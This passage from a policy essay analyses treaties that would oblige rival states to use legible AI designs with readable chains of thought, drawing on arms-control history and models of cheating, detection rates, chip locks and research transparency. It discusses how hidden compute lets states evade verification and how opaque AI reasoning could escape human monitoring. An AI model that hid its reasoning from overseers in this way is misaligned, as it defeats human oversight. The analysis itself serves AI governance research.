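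Moscow behaved in much the same way in the 1960s. Kieninger reports that it rejected a 1964 American proposal to freeze the two arsenals, because a freeze would have locked in American superiority. When President Johnson pressed for talks in 1967, Soviet leaders preferred to wait until they had caught up.

Japan accepted inferiority in 1922, and the Soviet Union refused it in 1946 and 1964, most likely because they expected different results from a race. Japan thought it would fall further behind, while the Soviet Union expected to catch up and eventually did. China's attitude to a legibility agreement may also depend on whether it expects to catch up. The agreement would be easier to accept than a freeze, because a laggard using legible designs could still improve its AI and overtake the leader. But if China had to open its laboratories before the United States accepted any restriction,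 the proposal would repeat one of the features that made the Baruch Plan unacceptable to the Soviet Union.

### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals in an arms race could usually both gain by agreeing to spend less while keeping the same military balance, but they seldom do. A state can ease its rival's fear of cheating by allowing inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse because inspectors also learn things that would help the rival in a war or an arms race. *Treaty-Following AI* borrows this idea when it warns of a tradeoff between security and transparency.

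In their model, one state might arm secretly and the other tries to detect it. A deal without inspections works only if the expected punishment outweighs the temptation to cheat. Leaving out the small discount for time, the condition is:

(p + d × (1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − cost of arming

p is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and d is the chance that the rival detects a round that fails. S is the surplus from the deal, which the cheat could lose. G is how much better off the cheat is with the new weapons than under punishment.

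In an invented example, S is 1, G is 5 and the cost of arming is 0.1. If p is 10%, the condition holds only if the rival detects at least a third of failed attempts. If p is 20%, the rival must detect at least seven-eighths of them, so faster arming requires much closer monitoring.

If spies and satellites cannot detect enough to deter cheating, a state has to admit inspectors. But the inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. No agreement is possible when deterring cheating requires more access than is safe to give.

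The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheats gains no head start over one that arms openly, so neither side is worse off for having signed, and both save the cost of the race.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending this tradeoff caused.

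Iraq is their most dramatic example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors until the American invasion in 2003. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also organised his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

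Between the world wars, the leading powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Spies could count battleships, which took years to build in open yards. Aircraft were harder to monitor because factories could switch from civilian to military production, so a treaty limiting them would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspectors partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want France to find out. The United States worried that Japan would learn about its defences in the Philippines through inspections.

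In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not safely accept them itself. The treaty signed in 1987 used narrower checks. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

An AI agreement would combine the easy case with the hard one. Large data centres resemble battleships because they are big, slow to build and visible from above. AI designs are more like aircraft, since the same model can serve a hospital or an army and nothing outside the building shows which design is running. A rule on total computing could therefore rely mostly on outside observation, but a rule on legibility needs inspectors or an equivalent of the missile sensor, and would also have to deal with the leakage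 of AI secrets. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development by two rivals but counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman describe would be additional.

In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman come close to describing a legibility tax. The interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that nobody had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Violations would have been easy to see, but the civilian economy would have lost a valuable technology. They say their model does not cover such restrictions and that the subject needs more research.

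### How far the cases carry over to AI

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. The MIRV decision supports this view, although in that case the United States refused. The Washington treaty contradicts it, since all three main navies saw battleships as central to their power and still agreed to limit them.

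| Case | Leader | What the leader would have given up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain in ships, United States in building capacity | Britain its larger fleet; the United States a race it could win | Both signed; the limits lasted until 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | Its monopoly, after controls were working | Soviet Union refused |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | United States | Tests above ground | Signed; testing continued underground |
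| MIRV ban, 1970 | United States | A new weapon it had nearly finished testing | No agreement; Soviet Union caught up |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1999 | United States | All nuclear explosions | US Senate refused |

Leading powers signed and ratified two of these agreements. Britain expected to lose its lead anyway, and in 1963 the United States had a good substitute for what it gave up. The American decision in 1922 is the best evidence that a state will limit a competition it could win. In these cases, no leading power permanently gave up a design in which it was far ahead and expected to stay ahead.

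Five cases are too few to give a reliable estimate of how often leading powers accept arms control. Even if the cases were independent and chosen at random, two acceptances out of five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. They are also famous cases, not a random sample, and four of them involve the same leading power, so they are not independent. They are more useful for showing which terms made consent easier than for predicting whether a government will sign.

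An AI treaty that required only readable reasoning or a separate translator would leave the leader with most of its capability, much as the 1963 treaty did by allowing underground testing. One that required fully traceable networks would be closer to the MIRV ban. If the United States follows its earlier pattern, it might accept the first kind of treaty and attach impossible conditions to the second.

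AI also differs from these weapons in ways that make agreement harder. Battleships and warheads had almost no civilian use, so limiting them saved money, whereas a legibility tax would also fall on businesses, hospitals and research. The tax would also weaken both signatories against outsiders, whereas Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Britain had a similar worry about outsiders in 1922, and the treaty had to include France and Italy so that Britain would not be the only European power under limits.

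The older treaties also had more time to work. The Washington limits lasted 14 years, and battleships took years to build. The treaty on missile defences that accompanied SALT I lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from developing defences against terrorists and rogue states, as Finke notes. A new AI architecture could, within months, change what both sides want from an agreement.

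## How the payoff from cheating grows with the penalty

The *cheating payoff* is what a state gains by secretly using unrestricted designs while its rival complies. It grows with the legibility tax, which is the capability states give up by using only permitted designs. A higher tax therefore makes an agreement harder to enforce as well as harder to keep. Between the wars, navies could tolerate battleships slightly over the limit because a small excess brought a small advantage. States can't assume that cheating on a legibility agreement would bring a similarly small advantage, because the advantage depends on the tax.

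### The immediate gain

A cheater escapes the tax while its rival bears it, so the cheater's capability relative to its rival's rises by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − τ)

The factor is 1.11 at a 10% tax, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. It grows slowly at first and then very fast. Raising the tax from 10% to 20% adds only 0.14 to the factor, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 5.

In the running example, a complying leader has a capability of 100 × (1 − τ) and a cheating laggard has 80, so the laggard overtakes once the tax τ passes 20%. This threshold is lower when the rivals start closer together. If the laggard started at 95, any tax above 5% would be enough.

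The next table shows each side's chance of winning in a ratio contest with m = 2. When both comply, the leader's chance is 0.61 and the laggard's is 0.39, whatever the tax. The figures are illustrations, not published results.

| Tax | Cheater's relative gain in capability | Leader's chance if it cheats | Laggard's chance if it cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 0.66 (+0.05) | 0.44 (+0.05) |
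| 20% | 1.25 times | 0.71 (+0.10) | 0.50 (+0.11) |
| 50% | 2 times | 0.86 (+0.25) | 0.72 (+0.33) |
| 90% | 10 times | 0.99 (+0.38) | 0.98 (+0.59) |

Cheating multiplies either side's odds by 1.23 at a 10% tax and by 4 at a 50% tax. The laggard gains more from cheating when the tax is large, because it starts with a lower chance and so has more room to improve. The gap is wider under the difference formula. With a = 0.1, cheating at a 10% tax adds 0.08 to the leader's chance and 0.13 to the laggard's. At a 50% tax, it adds 0.27 to the leader's and 0.68 to the laggard's.

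A cheater also avoids the delay that its rival accepts, which by the earlier conversion is 4.6 months if k is 2 and 15 months if k is 10. Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the size of the penalty determines whether voluntary promises are enough to keep reasoning readable or whether laws or international agreements are needed. In a companion post, *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of the three guesses that opaque designs will probably win out if they are more than about three times as efficient. That threshold is close to the break-even multiple of 2.8 for a seven-month lead.

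The post also reports an informal poll of people who work on technical AI safety. Their median guess was that opaque reasoning would be ten times as efficient as legible reasoning by the time AI matched human abilities in general, but the answers varied hugely. If the median guess is right, a laggard seven months behind could gain a lead of about eight months by cheating.

### How the gain compounds

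AI systems help to develop their successors, so a state with weaker AI may also progress more slowly. Suppose the tax slows a complying state's research by the fraction τ. In each month, a complying leader makes 1 − τ months of progress and a cheating laggard makes one full month. The gap closes by τ months every month, so:

months until the laggard overtakes = lead in months ÷ τ

If only the laggard cheats, a seven-month lead lasts 70 months at a 10% tax, 35 months at 20% and 14 months at 50%. If only the leader cheats, it gains 1.2 months a year on the laggard at 10% and six months a year at 50%.

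These figures rest on several assumptions:

- AI does nearly all of the research. If it did only half, a tax of τ would slow research by about half as much and the lead would last twice as long.
- Without the tax, both states would progress at the same steady speed.
- The laggard can use unrestricted designs on all its chips from the first day, and does not depend on copying the leader.
- The leader doesn't notice, or doesn't respond.

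The formula also leaves out the immediate loss of capability. In the running example, a 10% tax sets the leader back 3.5 months at once, so only half of the lead remains for compounding to erode. With both effects included, the laggard overtakes after 7 ÷ τ − 35 months. That gives the leader 105 months (almost nine years) to notice and respond at a 5% tax, 35 months at 10%, 12 months at 15%, and none at 20%.

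### Gan's model of a secret breakout

Gan's November 2026 model is the closest published analysis of how much monitoring a government would need, though it covers an agreement to pause AI development rather than one to use legible designs. In the model, two countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and each then decides whether to keep to the pause or resume development in secret.

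Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control of advanced AI adds 4. The two share control equally if both pause or both race, but a country that advances and gets no response from its rival takes all of it. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of countries that advance.

| What happens | Risk of catastrophe | Value to the country |
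|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It advances in secret and its rival keeps pausing | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while its rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

For example, a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring, each country would advance.

Monitoring makes cheating less attractive because a country that finds its rival cheating in time can restart its own programme. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If q is the chance that the rival finds out in time, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q. This falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when q is 32%.

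A country can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain to detect it. But a government might cheat anyway, perhaps because it misjudges the odds, and at the 32% threshold it would succeed 68% of the time.

The threat to restart the race must also be believable. A country that catches its rival cheating can race for a value of 1.0 or keep waiting for 0.6, so here it would race. If racing were dangerous enough, waiting would be better and the threat would not deter cheating.

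Inspectors in the model find violations at random, averaging m per month. The chance that they find one within the *response window*, the w months before the cheater's advantage becomes decisive, is 1 − exp(−m × w). For that chance to reach 32%, m × w must be at least 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring a country needs. With a 12-month window, the minimum is 0.032 findings per month, or about one every 31 months.

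The pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, with 0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from lower spending. Monitoring costs 27 per unit of m, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056 findings per month. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months, to deter cheating. With a shorter window, the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost them more than the agreement is worth.

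### Why the response window shrinks

The laggard in Gan's baseline starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the laggard gets 81% of its initial speed from copying the leader's methods. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy and must rely more on its own slower research.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster, even though the gap in capability has not changed.

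| Months into the pause | Time the laggard needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Value of the deal after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the deal stops being worthwhile 18.9 months into the planned 36-month pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it would rule out a deal from the start. Slow responses would also shorten cooperation, to 14.8 months if a country needed one month to restart its programme and to 10.9 months if it needed two.

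The countries can extend the deal by making it safer. If they also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and can check that they do, complying becomes more valuable, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

Gan chose the values, risks and monitoring costs as examples, so the dates illustrate which factors matter and do not forecast how long a treaty would last. Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. In the baseline, a laggard that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, at month 39.6. Cheating therefore benefits the laggard only if a temporary lead is useful, for instance in a cyber conflict.

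### Close rivals and unequal stakes

Cooperation is harder between countries with similar resources. If the laggard has as much computing power as the leader and does not depend on copying, it can close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. Neither side will pay for that much, although a deal could begin if monitoring cost half as much.

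When the two states are exactly equal, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating if the smallest advantage is decisive. A deal is possible only if the cheater needs a substantial lead before it can exploit it. Gan finds that the window is still too short for a deal if the cheater needs six months of full-speed progress. If it needs 12 months' worth, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

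Cooperation also ends sooner when the leader expects a larger share of control in a race. It ends at month 18.9 if the leader expects 50%, at month 10.8 if it expects 55%, and at month 2.9 if it expects 60%. As the laggard's expected share shrinks, a pause that preserves the shares is worth less to it, while a successful breakout is worth as much as before. The laggard therefore benefits least from the agreement and is the most tempted to cheat.

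### From a pause to a legibility tax

A pause resembles a 100% tax on progress. Under the formula lead ÷ τ, a laggard six months behind would then catch up in six months. Gan's model gives the same figure for a laggard that keeps pace entirely through its own research. Under a legibility agreement, the complying state keeps making progress, so a cheater takes longer to overtake it and gains less when it does.

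The following adaptation is an illustration, not a published result. It keeps the values of 1 for survival and 4 for control, but replaces the equal shares with the chances from the ratio contest (m = 2). It drops the development costs because both states keep building. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both comply, 12.5% if one cheats and 15% if both race.

For the laggard, complying is then worth 2.305 and racing is worth 2.177. Cheating under a 10% tax is worth 2.420 if the leader doesn't find out. Deterring the laggard from cheating requires a detection chance of (2.420 − 2.305) ÷ (2.420 − 2.177), or 47%. The last column assumes, as in Gan's model, that inspectors find violations at random and must do so before the laggard overtakes the leader.

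| Tax | Detection chance that deters the leader | Detection chance that deters the laggard | Time until a cheating laggard overtakes | Longest average search time that still deters the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None needed | 15% | 105 months | 54 years |
| 10% | 33% | 47% | 35 months | 4.6 years |
| 15% | 50% | 63% | 12 months | 1 year |
| 20% | 60% | 71% | 0 | No search is fast enough |

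If the tax triples from 5% to 15%, inspectors must work about 55 times as fast, because the temptation to cheat grows while the time to respond shrinks, and the two effects multiply. The calculation probably understates the temptation, because it counts the immediate gain from cheating but not the later growth.

A narrower lead allows only a very small tax. If the leader were two months ahead instead of seven, a cheating laggard would overtake it at once under any tax above about 6%.

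A laggard that depends on copying the leader would be less dangerous. Gan proves that a laggard never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the laggard could through its own research. If the laggard's own research provides only 19% of its speed, the tax would have to slow the leader by more than 81% before compounding alone let the laggard pass. With a smaller slowdown, the gap would narrow and then settle. But the 81% comes from fitting the model to assumed lead and catch-up times, so a government planning for a hostile rival would be unwise to rely on it.

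### Whether danger deters cheating

Unrestricted systems may be riskier for the state that builds them, which could weaken the link between the penalty and the temptation to cheat. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay on lessons from arms control, contrasts AI with India's nuclear weapons. India refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built a bomb and gained standing. On this view, a state can make itself safer by building a bomb alone but not by cheating on an AI agreement, because the harm from a misaligned system would not stop at the border of the country that built it.

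Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on security features for AI chips, turn this idea into a condition. They set the value of a kept agreement at 1 and treat both defeat and catastrophe as worth nothing. Neither side cheats if:

value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe in a race) × cheater's chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10%, a state needs a 74% chance of winning before cheating pays. If winning is worth 2, a chance of 56% is enough. The condition also implies that even certain victory does not justify cheating once the risk exceeds 1 − 1 ÷ (value of winning), which is one-third when winning is worth 1.5. (The published text misprints this threshold as 1 ÷ the value of winning.)

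The 10% figure draws on a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume an uncoordinated race would be riskier than that, and add the danger of war between great powers.

In the running example, a leader that cheats under a 10% tax has a 66% chance of winning, below the 74% threshold. The leader's chance passes the threshold at a tax of 26%, and the laggard's at 53%. The leader passes it at a lower tax because the condition gives both sides the same value from the agreement, although the leader would have better prospects in a race. Aarne and Petrie concede that real governments would rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes cheating more tempting than their model suggests.

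Danger also weakens the response to cheating. Suppose the legibility illustration uses Gan's higher risks, which are 20% if one side cheats and 40% if both race. The laggard then has no reason to cheat until the tax passes about 15%. But until the tax reaches about 35%, a leader that caught the laggard cheating would do better to keep complying than to race. Between about 15% and 35%, the laggard has a reason to cheat and the leader's threat to race is not credible, so the leader would need a milder punishment, such as cutting off chip sales.

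Gan finds the same problem in a version of the pause where a full race carries an 80% risk. At first, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating because the leader would not carry out its threat. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. When a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the deal adds so little safety that it lasts just 0.1 months at the baseline cost of monitoring.

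*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that verification can stabilize a race early on but still fail near the end. If inspections show the laggard that its rival is about to deploy a decisive system, the laggard may rush out an unsafe one first because it expects to lose everything otherwise. The paper recommends pairing verification with a way to share the winner's gains, so that coming second is no longer a total loss.

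### Whether large violations are easier to detect

A big advantage should be harder to keep secret than a small one. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that the risk of leaks and whistleblowing rises with the size of a development and the number of people who know about it. In the running example, evading a 10% tax gains 3.5 months, which an observer could easily miss. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan described the gap between the best Chinese and American models only as "several months or more". A gain of 31 months, the delay from a hundredfold compute multiple, would be conspicuous as soon as the cheater used it.

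Detection would have to improve quickly to cancel out the growing temptation to cheat. In the illustration, the chance of detection needed to deter the laggard rises from 47% at a 10% tax to 71% at 20% and 89% at 50%. Nobody has measured how the chance of detection changes with the advantage a cheater gains, so we don't know whether it would rise this fast.

Physical inspections catch large violations more reliably, too. Aarne and Petrie describe testing one in every 1,000 security devices fitted to AI chips. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same formula, the chance is about 10% for a batch of 100 and over 99% for 5,000.

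But a higher penalty also lets a cheater get by with fewer chips. An unrestricted system needs only 1/k as much computing as a legible one to match it, so the cheater needs half as many chips if k is 2, a tenth as many if k is 10, and a hundredth as many if k is 100. Having fewer chips makes them harder to find, although the larger advantage is easier to notice when the system is used.

The payoff from cheating therefore depends heavily on how many chips a state can hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that, if the United States carried out Plan A competently, a well-run Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% range, quoted by a commenter on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*. China has about 10% of the world's AI computing, so the hidden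 part would be between a hundredth and a seventh of its total. A secret unrestricted programme would beat China's own declared legible systems only if k were above 7 when the hidden share is a seventh, or above 100 when it is a hundredth. It would need a much higher k to beat American systems, which use several times as many chips.

OpenAI's monitorability tax falls on the computing needed to run a model, so a state escapes much of it only by running the forbidden design at scale. This considerably weakens the temptation to cheat for the less demanding designs. With a k of 2, the immediate-gain formula applies only to a state that can cheat on most of its chips, including those inspectors visit, whereas a small secret site could be enough with a k of 100.

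### Sharing forbidden advances at once

A state has less reason to develop a forbidden design if its rival gets the design at the same time. The AI Futures Project makes this argument for total research transparency, a regime that would make nearly all research public and the one it prefers for Plan A. AI companies now compete largely through better algorithms that others don't have. If everyone can see every new method immediately, a company that pays to develop one gets no lasting advantage.

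The group's main example is opaque reasoning. Many researchers would regret losing readable chains of thought, but each company has a reason to explore alternatives in case a competitor does so first. Under total transparency, a company could wait, because it would see any serious attempt by a competitor as it happened. The public could also search the research records for violations, and would be harder to outwit than a small team of overworked auditors.

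If only government auditors saw the research, companies would again have a reason to develop opaque methods. A company that had already invested in one would also have a reason to persuade its government that the method was safer than it looked.

Transparency shortens a complying state's response to cheating, because the state can switch to the forbidden design as soon as it decides to, without first having to discover the method. It would still need time to train a new system. In Gan's baseline, each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months. Transparency does not keep the state level with the cheater before it switches, because it cannot use the forbidden design while it obeys the treaty.

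The argument also covers only declared research. A secret project can read what others publish without publishing anything itself. The AI Futures Project accepts that algorithms would reach secret projects, so Plan A lets computing power grow while restricting new algorithms. *Additional research for Plan A* explains that methods spread to secret projects but computing power doesn't. A commenter asks what would stop a secret project from working out the forbidden algorithms for itself. Nothing in the plan seems to rule that out, so the defence depends on the secret project having too few chips to benefit, and it weakens as the penalty rises.

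The group expects only about two-thirds of algorithmic progress to leak, even among declared projects. If a forbidden method were worth 15 months and a rival could immediately use two-thirds of it, the cheater would keep about a five-month advantage.

Full transparency has major political drawbacks. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the AI evaluation organisation METR, says that such a regime would practically wipe out the intellectual property of some of the world's most powerful companies and that the United States would lose much of its lead. The author expects a more limited system built on independent audits. A leader would have to weigh that certain loss against a lower risk that its rival cheats.

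A lighter option is to disclose what a design can do without disclosing how to build it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* proposes that AI companies report regularly, with outside verification, how much complex reasoning their models could do without showing it in the chain of thought. The reports would also cover whether copies of a model could communicate in ways that people cannot read. Two states could exchange such reports to get early warning if either moved towards opaque designs. The reports would not give the rival the method, so they would do less to remove the advantage of having it than disclosing the method would.

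### Verification or locked chips

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that would rely on a proposed device placed beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. In a verification-only agreement, the device reports whether the chip's work complied with the rules, and the other side responds if it did not. In a hardware-enforced agreement, the device stops work that breaks the rules, and changing those rules requires digital signatures from all the major participants.

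Aarne and Petrie expect verification alone to be more stable than locked chips in most cases, even though locks keep a government from simply deciding to abandon the treaty. If one side breaks a verification-only agreement, the other can drop its own restrictions as soon as it finds out. But when one side secretly defeats the locks, its rival's chips stay restricted until the rival can unlock them too. The cheater might prolong its advantage by refusing to sign a change to the rules.

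In Gan's terms, the locks add to the delay in responding. If a rival needed two months to free its chips, the baseline agreement would last 10.9 months instead of 18.9. The comparison is only an illustration, because locks would also make cheating harder.

Hardware enforcement has the advantage when even a brief violation could be decisive. If monitoring worked in near real time, the cheater would have to finish within hours, which Aarne and Petrie did not find plausible in 2025. They also warn that chips can apply only rules that a program can check. A chip could confirm that a model was approved or had saved its reasoning text, but inspectors would probably still have to judge whether the text was readable.

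Locking chips would slow the release of postponed progress if the agreement collapsed for both states. Under verification alone, both keep large numbers of chips that they could switch to forbidden designs overnight. *Additional research for Plan A* reports a similar criticism by Tom Davidson, who calls such computing "dry tinder", and *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* warns of a gold rush if developers keep their models readable for a while and then give up. The amount of progress released would depend on the penalty, k. It would be about 4.6 months if k were 2 and 31 months if k were 100. But if only one state broke the locks, it would get the whole gain to itself, which is 31 months when k is 100.
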